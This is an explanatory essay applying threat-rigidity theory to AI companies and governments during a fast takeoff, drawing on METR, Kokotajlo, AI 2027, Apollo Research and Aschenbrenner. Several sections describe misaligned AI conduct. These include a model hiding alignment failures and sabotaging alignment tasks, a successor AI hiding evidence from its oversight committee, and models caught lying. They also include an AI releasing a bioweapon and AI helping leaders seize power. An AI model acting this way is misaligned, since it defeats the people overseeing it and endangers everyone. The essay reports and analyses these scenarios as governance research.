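# Would AI developers and governments become rigid and closed during a fast AI takeoff?

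## What threat-rigidity theory predicts for a fast AI takeoff

Threat-rigidity is the tendency of people, groups and organizations under threat to restrict information, concentrate control and fall back on well-learned responses. The management scholars Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton set out the idea in a 1981 paper, and later researchers have applied it to settings including corporate layoffs and emergency management. If AI capabilities rose very fast, the heads of a few companies and the officials who deal with them would face the largest decisions. This small inner circle, who would know the latest capabilities, would be under the kind of pressure the theory describes.

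Writers on AI disagree about what the inner circle would then do. Some expect it to close ranks and decide badly. Others think a small, secret group is the right response to a dangerous technology, and still others expect leaders to drift, gamble or open up. Nobody has lived through a fast AI takeoff, so all of them are forecasting, but they can draw on older crises, simulations, and what companies and governments did as AI sped up in 2025 and 2026.

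### The takeoff and its clock

A fast takeoff is a rise in AI capability so quick that years or decades of change happen in months or a few years. The main cause would be AI doing AI research, since each better AI speeds up the research that produces the next one.

The best measurement of this loop so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Over about eleven weeks, METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal performance data for released and unreleased models, along with figures on staffing and training compute (the computing power used to train a model), and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and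 Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). The researchers confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. They guessed that most of the gain came from AI's help with the research, and they found no bottleneck that would soon stop the acceleration.

The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate may also hold only for tasks that a computer can grade. Outsiders cannot resolve these uncertainties because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

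Doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger change in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that their labor must speed up about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The calculation treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate while capability improves twice as fast, the algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor must rise by the square of the gain, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because researchers also use up the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

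If the effect compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year. It is not yet clear whether it will compound. METR believed that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might. So far, METR has observed a doubling at one company, and the takeoff is still a prediction.

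If a century of progress came in five years, change would run 20 times faster than usual (100 ÷ 5), and decision-makers would have about 18 days (365 ÷ 20) for a problem that once allowed a year's inquiry. A commission that still took a full year would report after twenty years' worth of change.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, considers a milder case, in which events move ten times faster. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

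The speed-up would also be uneven. Laboratories that run on AI could accelerate while people kept thinking, talking and learning at the old rate and legislatures kept their usual schedules. The Forethought paper compares this to going through all the technological change of 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. The paper accepts that AI advisers might recover some of the lost time, but forecasts that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how quickly good decisions could be made.

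### How the 1981 model works

Threat-rigidity theory applies only when there is a threat, so a short deadline alone is not enough. Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Downsizing changes in the work environment for creativity*, define a threat as an external event or circumstance in which people, groups or organizations perceive impending harm to their vital interests. A company head who sees a fast takeoff mainly as a prize does not fit this definition, but one who fears that a rival will win the prize does, as does a head of state who fears that another country will.

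In the threat-rigidity model, a perceived threat has two simultaneous effects. The first is a restriction of information, in which decision-makers attend to less, use fewer channels and consider fewer options. The second is a constriction of control, in which influence over decisions moves to fewer people, higher in the hierarchy. Together, these effects make those under threat tend toward the response they have learned best, which Staw, Sandelands and Dutton called the dominant response. For AI leaders, that means applying a course of action learned in earlier situations to a new one, whether or not it fits.

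The three authors traced this sequence at three levels. An individual under stress relies on prior expectations, fixes on the most prominent cues and misses peripheral ones, and can fail to take in a plain warning. For example, a chief executive who is certain that the danger is a competitor's launch may search every briefing for news of the competitor and skim a page on the odd behavior of the company's own model.

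Members of a threatened group pull together, rally to the existing leader and press one another to agree, while their ties to other groups weaken. They reach consensus partly by ignoring divergent solutions and playing down dissenters, and the dominant members gain influence. The psychologist Irving Janis had already described a similar pattern, which he called groupthink, and attributed it to the group's cohesion, or closeness. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw and colleagues noticed that every case Janis used also involved an external threat, so the threat may have come first. They also cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive did not worsen its decisions as Janis had predicted. Bringing in strangers and independent directors could protect a company if closeness were the cause, but it may not help if the cause is threat,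 because the newcomers may become rigid too.

The threat to an organization is usually scarce resources, competition or a shrinking market. Messages overload the communication channels, so managers process less of what arrives and rely on what they already know. Authority moves to the center and procedures become more formal. The organization also cuts costs and tries to become more efficient, which in an AI company could mean cutting whatever does not help it release its next model. This application to AI companies is an inference from the theory, which predates the AI industry by decades.

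All of this feels ordinary to the people inside. Teams under pressure praise themselves for loyalty, unity and decisive leadership. Psych Safety describes the conditions that stop people from speaking up as a threatened team's normal response, not a sign that the team has broken down.

### Two conditions on the prediction

Staw and colleagues predicted that a threatened group becomes rigid and closed only if it blames the threat on something outside itself and expects to overcome it. If members blame their own failings or expect to lose, they predicted that cohesion falls, the leader's position weakens, members dissent openly and control loosens. Later writers often cite the model as if threat always made groups rigid and closed.

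A fast takeoff could present either kind of threat, sometimes both to the same people at about the same time. A rival developer a few weeks behind, or a foreign government with its own program, is an outside threat that leaders may well expect to beat, and the theory predicts that their organizations would become more closed in response. If a company's own model deceived its testers, the threat would be internal. Staff might then turn against management, and the theory would predict leaks, resignations and argument. Leaders have some influence over which explanation their staff believe, so a chief executive who could present an internal failure as the work of an outside attacker would, on this model, keep the group together for longer.

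The other condition is whether change is gradual or radical. When change is gradual, a response that worked last time will probably work again, and falling back on it saves time. Rigidity makes the threat worse when change is radical, because the old lessons no longer apply. Staw and colleagues therefore called the effect two-edged, since it makes an organization more likely to survive some threats and less likely to survive others. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a later review for emergency managers, similarly concludes that learned responses can be effective but often fail against a threat that is large, new and unforeseen.

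Rigidity would not always be harmful in a fast takeoff, even though a fast takeoff is by definition radical change. Many of the problems would be old ones, such as a stolen password or a leaked document, and for these the practiced response is the right one. Rigidity does harm when leaders treat a new problem as an old one, and in the first weeks they may have no way to tell the two apart.

### How far to trust the model

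Staw and colleagues built their model by reviewing earlier studies and ran no experiment themselves. They drew on stress experiments for individuals, research on cohesion and conformity for groups, and studies of crisis and retrenchment for organizations. Much of the evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. The three literatures used "threat" and "control" in overlapping but not identical senses, and Staw and colleagues admitted that this left their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. The claim that a company under threat behaves like a frightened person is best read as a well-argued proposition.

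Threat-rigidity theory has been tested less than its popularity suggests, despite four decades of follow-up. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025), a review of that literature in the *Journal of Management*, found that researchers using the theory had often not kept to its assumptions and core arguments, and had done little to develop it. It recommended that future research identify which kinds of threat produce rigidity, find the contexts in which the theory stops holding, and develop better methods for following rigidity and its results across levels and over time. All of these gaps matter for AI. In particular, a forecaster would want to know whether a threat that is also an enormous opportunity produces rigidity, but researchers have not yet established which more familiar threats do.

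Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003), in *Organizing For Resilience*, complained that scholars treated rigidity as an automatic response to adversity. The 1981 model does not support that reading, because it predicts the reverse for groups that blame themselves. The model gives a reason to look for rigidity among AI leaders and some idea of when to expect it, but no figure for how likely it is.

### The same claim about governments

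Political scientists have a related claim, the crisis-centralization thesis, which holds that authority in government moves to the top, and to small groups, during a crisis. Charles Hermann's 1963 article *Some Consequences of Crisis Which Limit the Viability of Organizations* is an early source. According to the thesis, the people accountable for a decision take it over with a few close advisers, and bureaucratic bargaining and public opinion matter much less. Hermann and Dayton, in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers* (2009), tested the claim on 77 crises that the policymakers involved had seen as highly threatening, from the Bhopal chemical disaster to the war in Kosovo. Authority moved to the top in 61% of the cases where leaders felt both surprised and short of time, 67% of those where they felt only one of the two, and 46% of those where they felt neither. The 46%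 figure is one of several results that count against automatic centralization. The thesis is narrower than threat-rigidity because it concerns who decides and leaves open whether they decide badly, since a president can take a decision away from the agencies and still read everything they send.

### Three predictions and their signs

Threat-rigidity theory predicts that AI leaders would consult fewer people, take in less information, and rely on familiar approaches. The table gives two observable signs of each, with an innocent explanation that would look the same from outside.

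| Prediction | Two signs | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower counsel | Fewer people or offices take part than in earlier decisions of the same kind. Leaders take over decisions that written procedures give to a board, a committee or an agency. | Delay has become so costly that leaders cut consultation deliberately. |
| Less information | Leaders end or shrink outside reviews of their systems. Warnings and alternative options stop reaching the people who decide. | The company hides more from rivals and the public, while its leaders see as much as before. |
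| Familiar playbooks | Leaders justify a choice by an earlier episode without asking where the two differ. They keep to a plan after the facts behind it have changed. | Leaders are carrying out a plan that they made in advance for this very event. |

Every sign in the table is a change, so identifying one requires evidence of how the organization behaved before. If a company has always kept its decisions to five people, doing so again is not evidence of a response to threat. The change should also follow something the leaders saw as a threat, and it should be weaker or absent in similar organizations whose leaders saw none. Few cases will meet this whole standard, but those that meet half of it are still better evidence than an anecdote about a secretive leader.

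Even a calm leader might consult fewer people during a fast takeoff, because there is less time. When change runs twenty times faster, as much happens during a two-week consultation as once happened in 40 weeks. Decisions that could safely have waited are therefore a better test of rigidity, because a leader who shuts people out of those as well is probably not doing it to save time. It also helps to know whether the leader tried to get advice faster, for instance by keeping outside experts on call, before doing without it.

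The second prediction concerns the information that reaches decision-makers, whereas outsiders mostly see what a company lets out. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions in METR's assessment made its work harder to check. McCandlish defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The redactions limited what the public learned but took no information away from Anthropic's leaders. The company had just invited outside researchers to study its internal data, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Secrecy can still slowly cause the kind of damage the theory describes, because outsiders cannot warn a company about a system they do not know exists.

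The prediction about familiar playbooks is the hardest of the three to judge. Hermann and Dayton's data give it some support. Path dependence, in which earlier choices steer later ones, appeared in 71% of the crises that policymakers found both surprising and urgent, and in no more than a third of the crises of any other type. But only 15 crises were both surprising and urgent, and graduate students wrote the underlying case studies, although the researchers discarded the weaker ones and had trained coders score the rest.

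A well-prepared leader and a rigid one may behave alike, since both act at once and neither reconsiders what to do. The response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 shows how preparation can turn into rigidity. On Hermann and Dayton's reading, President George W. Bush had anticipated such an emergency and believed that the new Department of Homeland Security would carry out its plans. By then the department had put more of its money and attention into terrorism than into disasters, and the Louisiana National Guard was in Iraq. Relying on the plan had been reasonable until those facts changed. To tell preparation from rigidity in an AI crisis, an observer would need to check whether anyone had the job of noticing such changes and whether the leaders listened to that person.

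## The view that leaders would close ranks and decide badly

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects that a few dozen people would make the biggest decisions in a fast takeoff and would be badly placed to notice their own mistakes. He made this argument in April 2025 in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay for his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means an AI system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He bases his argument on what each party would want, not on research about organizations, and hardly any of it depends on a leader panicking.

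### How the circle would close

AI companies have new systems before the public hears of them. In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. The same delay would hide far more in a fast takeoff. If progress were ten times faster, six months of unannounced work would equal five years of progress at the old rate.

Secrets tend to leak when many people share them, but a company whose AI did most of the research could limit them to a few people. Kokotajlo contrasted this with Google's attempts to keep quiet about Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, a project that analyzed military drone footage. He also expected AI companies to tighten security and divide their staff into silos, so that only the leaders, the security staff and a few teams would know what the newest system could do.

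The leaders would then have reasons to keep the secret longer. They would fear a public backlash and worry that news of their progress would make competitors race harder. Privately, they might also fear being shut down. Meanwhile, the AI would keep speeding up their research.

Kokotajlo thinks the company's leaders would tell the White House about the project, even if they were working against the public's interests. If the President first learned of it from a whistleblower, the President might stop it. But if the company had already described it as a dangerous technology to keep out of Chinese hands, the President would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House could also help the company with security and discredit anyone who spoke out. But the President would lack the expertise to judge whether the AI was safe, and would hesitate to consult many outside experts because each one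 might leak.

That leaves a few dozen people to make the AI trustworthy and check whether they have succeeded. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously and which remedies are too expensive. In Kokotajlo's examples, they might have to decide whether the security team may use the AI to identify employees who leak, or whether the AI should alert the public if the people who control it become corrupt. A redesign might let researchers read the model's thoughts, but it would be expensive and produce a weaker model. If the model's research reached a conclusion that embarrassed the people in charge, they could retrain the model until it stopped reaching that conclusion.

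### A false belief and too much power

Kokotajlo thinks the AI will most likely become broadly superhuman and misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend, while the small group believes all is well. He expects most alignment failures to be benign, in that the AI does nothing to stop people from noticing and fixing them. In other cases, the AI would try to hide the failure. He expects hurried, automated development to produce at least a few of these hidden failures, and a single one could be catastrophic once an AI is more capable than people and has wide permissions.

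A small group would be more likely to miss such a failure because fewer people would be looking for it, and those who had approved the work would want to believe they had not taken a huge risk. Kokotajlo estimates that opening the work to outsiders would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, but he does not say how he reached that range. He also gives rough probabilities for the different kinds of misalignment, but they add up to 95% and two of the labels do not appear in his list, so they are weak evidence.

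Even if the AI were aligned, the people giving it orders would have unprecedented power and could tell it to help them take over the US government. Kokotajlo also describes a less extreme case that is easier to imagine. Leaders who had made reckless decisions during the race might fear being put on trial if they gave up control, and ask their AI how to avoid it.

### Why Kokotajlo gave up on secrecy

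Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would start an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AI to seize power. By 2025 he had decided that the race was happening anyway, and that rivals would go about as fast as they could whether or not a company announced its progress. He also expected the Chinese government to find out regardless, so secrecy would mostly keep the American public uninformed.

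He had also underrated the danger of concentrated power. He had thought the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first, but came to believe that even good people would be tempted to abuse their position. He now prefers a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and outside scientists can study them, while their weights (the files needed to run them) stay secret. He was not confident in this reasoning, and even less confident in any particular set of policies.

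Kokotajlo's position has since hardened. In 2026, *AI 2040*, from his team at the AI Futures Project, recommended that the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. He thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan.

One reader commenting on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that openness would not spread power, because whoever chooses the AI's goals before it exists holds the power. If the developers told the President, the power would pass to the President. If they went public and tried to let everyone decide, either the government would take over the process or the result would be close to random, because nobody has a faithful way to combine the preferences of a whole population.

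The objection seriously challenges Kokotajlo's hope of avoiding concentrated power, but it is less of a problem for his argument about misalignment, because outside scientists could still catch a deceptive model even if the same few people kept making the decisions. Kokotajlo accepts that those people would still decide, and claims only that they would hear from a wider range of people first.

### One committee, two endings

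*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story, based on similar reasoning, about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release a model called Agent-2. The only people who know its full abilities are the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials and some Chinese spies. China steals the model the next month.

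The government then tightens security, and by May it requires clearances for anyone working on the models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathize with AI safety, fearing that they will blow the whistle. Britain's AI safety institute learns nothing about the new models, because OpenBrain had agreed to share models with it only before deployment, which OpenBrain defined as release outside the company.

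In September the safety team finds signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against the company. Adding random noise to the model improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage them. The team asks to shelve Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Amid the outcry, the White House and the company set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

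In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Some quick fixes make the warning signs go away, and the leaders are too easily convinced that they have dealt with the risk. The company ignores later memos from the safety team, as it ignored earlier warnings. The silo has about ten human alignment researchers and 300,000 copies of Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, which learns what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. The AI eventually releases a bioweapon that kills everyone.

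In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, which increases its alignment expertise fivefold and reduces groupthink. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down.

Decision-making then becomes closed again. The President has OpenBrain take over most of its American rivals' computing power, and a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the AI. A few of the people in charge fantasize about taking over the world, but hold back partly because they fear their allies or the AIs would betray them. When the opposition's presidential candidate demands that Congress take control, the Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow.

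*AI 2027* fits the threat-rigidity model better than a story in which leaders only closed ranks would. Agent-4 is an internal failure, and the model predicts that such failures loosen control and bring dissent into the open. Employees leak information, and their protests stop the White House from replacing the chief executive. The leaders who want to continue keep pointing to DeepCent, an outside threat they expect to beat.

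This scenario is not evidence of what leaders would do. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play an unfolding crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. But they present the result as one of many possible futures. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful path. The two 6–4 votes are therefore not estimates of the odds. Kokotajlo also wrote the essay on secrecy, so its agreement with the scenario is not independent support.

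Some of the scenario's assumptions have also changed. OpenBrain's competitors start three to nine months behind, but the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) noted that a few companies were by then competing for the lead. The group lengthened its forecasts in 2025, but on November 10, 2026, it announced that the intelligence explosion, its term for the runaway phase of AI research, looked likely to happen in 2027 after all.

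### Progress that outsiders cannot see

A company could escape outside correction even if its leaders were calm and willing to listen. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) make this case in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report on internal deployment from the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system inside the company, often before the public knows the system exists. They expect companies to keep their best systems internal for longer as those systems become able to do the work of AI researchers, the scarcest and most valuable labor a company has. Selling access would also help competitors catch up. If the first company to reach AGI takes the whole market, the revenue from selling an earlier model may look small by comparison.

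Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had only thin evidence that this had begun. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These delays do not show that anyone was hiding a lead. OpenAI used part of the Voice Engine delay for safety research, which Stix and colleagues praised.

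Stix and colleagues use a short calculation to illustrate how much a company could hide. They assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so that after a year the same performance takes a third of the training compute. If an internal AI system raises the yearly gain to nine times, efficiency grows as 9^t, where t is the time in years. Because 9^0.5 = 3, the company makes a normal year's gain in six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but on an exponential curve it is a doubling. A true tripling would mean a gain of 27 times a year, and the company would make a normal year's gain in four months.

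In 2025 this was hypothetical, but if Cotra's estimate for Anthropic's algorithms is right, one company has already reached that speed. The public knows about it only because Anthropic gave METR access, which supports Stix and colleagues' point that outsiders depend on the company's permission. Better algorithms don't require new data centers, so runaway software progress might give no visible warning.

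Stix and colleagues also suspected that companies would apply weaker safeguards to internal systems, since safeguards can reduce a model's abilities and an internal failure does less damage to a company's reputation. They had no public evidence for this in 2025. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, said in October 2026 that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

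Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, put the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at about 50% in an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. He thinks such an explosion could put an enormously powerful technology under the control of a few hundred or a few thousand people. Kokotajlo's figure of a few dozen is smaller, but it counts the people who would judge whether the AI was safe.

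Leaders today depend on people who can refuse them. Soldiers must disobey illegal orders, and officials who doubt that a surveillance program is lawful can question it or work slowly. Developers could build AI that obeys every instruction. A head of state who replaced much of the civil service with such systems would no longer face that check, and neither would a chief executive who used millions of them to pursue political power. In the threat-rigidity model, influence moves up the hierarchy while the people below still do the work and can object, but leaders with obedient AI would no longer need those people.

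Davidson also recognizes that fast-moving events could make centralization look reasonable, since a single trusted leader could act at once. He calls this extremely dangerous and would rather use AI to speed up democratic decisions, for instance by having it draft agreements between governments for people to approve.

### Fear, self-interest and security

Most of these predictions do not depend on threat-rigidity. The table shows the main motive for each predicted behavior and whether leaders who felt no threat would act the same way.

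| Predicted behavior | Main motive | Would calm leaders do it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding new capabilities from the public | Self-interest and security | Yes, if rivals could copy them or regulators might step in |
| Telling the President early | Self-interest | Yes, as protection against whistleblowers |
| Keeping outside experts away | Security | Often, because each expert might leak |
| Dismissing signs of misalignment | Threat-rigidity and wishful thinking | Less often |
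| Continuing because a rival is close | Threat-rigidity or strategy | Sometimes, depending on the cost of stopping |
| Using AI to gain or keep power | Self-interest | Yes, if they were ambitious |

Dismissing signs of misalignment is the clearest case of restricted information, and a little evidence suggests it may already be happening. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported the worries of more than two dozen sources. Some of them said that executives were out of touch with the size of the safety risks, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026). But executives may have heard the same warnings and disagreed, and a few dozen people at two large companies may not be typical.

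Which remedies could work depends on why leaders close ranks. An adviser whose job is to disagree might help a leader who has become rigid under pressure, but a leader who is hiding something on purpose would keep that adviser out, and only an outside rule or a leak would change the result. Deliberate secrecy can also lead to rigidity. Leaders might send outsiders away for sound security reasons in a calm period, then find in a crisis that nobody is left to contradict them.

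### The Manhattan Project analogy

Kokotajlo supports several of his expectations with the Manhattan Project, the secret US program that built the first atomic bombs. He says the people running it hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, so Stalin knew more about it than American legislators did. If AI followed the same course, secrecy would remove domestic oversight without keeping information from the foreign rival that prompted the secrecy.

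The Manhattan Project is only one case, and it differs from AI development in important ways. It was a single government program, and its existence was secret. AI companies advertise their goal of building AGI, and a member of Kokotajlo's group testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Companies can still hide how capable their latest models are. The analogy therefore supports predicting that legislators will be months out of date, but not that they will know nothing.

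There are also several AI companies close together, and their staff talk to each other. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from rival companies. This contact makes secrets harder to keep than in a single guarded program, so the analogy may overstate how long secrecy would last. It may also understate the pressure for secrecy, because leaders have more competitors to fear.

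One of Kokotajlo's examples is evidence against his view. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life. A small, closed group did the calculations, argued about them and correctly concluded that this would not happen.

Kokotajlo expects AI leaders to face arguments with equally high stakes that rely less on calculation and more on speculation. The physicists could work from known laws of nature, but AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will develop in training, and they cannot reliably measure those goals afterward. A few experts may be enough when they can calculate the answer, but leaving people out does more harm when the experts have to rely on judgment. A misaligned AI might also hide its flaws from the people testing it, which an atomic bomb could not do.

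## The view that a small, secret group is the right response

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, thinks there should be a Manhattan Project for AI. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he argued that no startup could handle superintelligence and that the US government would take over its development by 2027 or 2028. If he is right, leaders who centralized decisions and restricted information during a fast takeoff would be responding sensibly to the danger, even if they seemed rigid to outsiders.

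### Aschenbrenner's Project

Aschenbrenner expects about a year in which the situation changes every week. In his example, safety tests on the newest AI give ambiguous results, and its developers consider delaying the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and begun its own intelligence explosion. Someone has to decide quickly whether to wait. He thinks regulators who spend years on evaluations and standards would be too slow, and that competing companies would be tempted to keep racing.

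A single project could also choose to go slower. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter, Aschenbrenner estimates that a lead of one to two years over China would leave a reasonable margin for safety, such as six extra months of alignment research, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. Rival companies could use a shared lead for safety only if they all slowed down together, whereas a merged project would need just one decision. This is his best argument for central command, but it assumes that the person in command would want to slow down. He is confident that a government project would be better than the alternative, but not that it would be competent.

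He also wants clear responsibility. Someone will command what he compares to a weapon of mass destruction, and he would rather that be a government constrained by courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders than a chief executive or a nonprofit board. He notes that the AI companies' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. But Davidson warns that obedient AI could replace the people who can refuse orders. If that happened, the government would be less constrained as the project succeeded.

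Nuclear command is not a reassuring model either. An American president can order a launch alone. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that most Americans are uncomfortable with this and that members of Congress have proposed limits. Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy helpful insofar as it shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

Aschenbrenner calls for a highly centralized project, but one less secret than the original Manhattan Project. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would know about the project, unlike in the 1940s, and he suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. Allied democracies would join. Companies would pursue civilian uses once the initial danger had passed,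 and developers would still release open models a couple of years behind the best.

Little of this had happened two years later. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's predictions in May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or were on track, while the political ones had mostly failed so far. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. Some of the deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so Aschenbrenner may still prove right.

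### A security case against the Project

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) also treat AI as a matter of national security, but their 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, rejects a Manhattan Project for AI. Satellites would easily spot the facility, and the three expect that China would sabotage it rather than accept permanent inferiority or the risk of the US losing control of its AI.

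Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers will instead hold one another back by threatening to disable any AI project that aims at dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The methods range from spying and covert tampering to cyberattacks on cooling systems and, in the extreme, missile strikes. They recommend inspections because this deterrence works better if rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary data center. AI inspectors might one day read a rival's code and report only whether it complied with the rules.

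They reserve strict secrecy for model weights and research ideas that could help terrorists. If someone publishes the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, nobody can take them back. They would protect this information from well-funded terrorist groups and insiders who want to release it on principle, but would not try to secure it against China. Doing so could take years, and they report that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. Forcing those researchers out would send their talent abroad.

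| | Aschenbrenner | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops the most advanced AI | One national project, with allies | Companies in several responsible states |
| Government's role | Takes charge, perhaps through a joint venture | Light regulation, such as mandatory testing and clearer liability |
| Security must hold against | China and every other state | Well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders |
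| Conditions for researchers | Intense vetting, constant monitoring, less freedom to leave | Background checks and access only to what they need |
| Who can look in | Congress | Rival governments, through inspections |

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this deterrence would work, because rivals might not recognize a bid for superintelligence in time or might not dare to stop it. North Korea gambled correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear program. He also thinks the rewards for secretly breaking such an arrangement would be immense, which is a reason to expect secret projects but doesn't show that they would be desirable.

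### Three kinds of secrecy

Leaders could keep secret their model weights and attack methods, what their AI can do, or how they make decisions about it. People who argue for secrecy often don't distinguish between these, though the case for each is different.

The case for protecting weights is strong, and even Kokotajlo accepts it. Whoever steals them gets the finished model without paying to train it. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), an earlier RAND report found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing weights. There is a similar case for protecting attack methods, because publishing one cannot be undone.

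Research ideas are harder to protect because they exist in people's heads. The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways they can escape, including a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Its main remedy is compartmentalization, which means telling each person only what they need to know. The first levels of protection are good corporate practice. The top two, designed to defend against highly capable states, could require isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Such limits would start to cut off the outside contact that helps people find mistakes.

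Aschenbrenner accepted this drawback because he expected American companies to be years ahead. He thought that if they kept their algorithmic secrets, their advantage could equal having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. By 2026, China's leading models were only about three to eight months behind, according to estimates in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, even if the whole gap came from algorithms, a three-month lead would equal having only 1.3 times as much computing power (2^(3/8)), and an eight-month lead twice as much (2^(8/8)). Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap is small because companies leaked their secrets, as he predicted, and that each month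 of lead would matter more in a takeoff.

His best historical example concerns graphite. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi, working in the US, found that graphite looked suitable for sustaining a nuclear chain reaction, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. Early the next year Walther Bothe measured graphite in Germany, made an error and concluded that it would not work. With no published result to correct him, the German project turned to heavy water, and Aschenbrenner thinks this choice doomed it. But Bothe's error survived because the people who could have corrected it were not talking to him, and a closed AI project could preserve its own errors in the same way.

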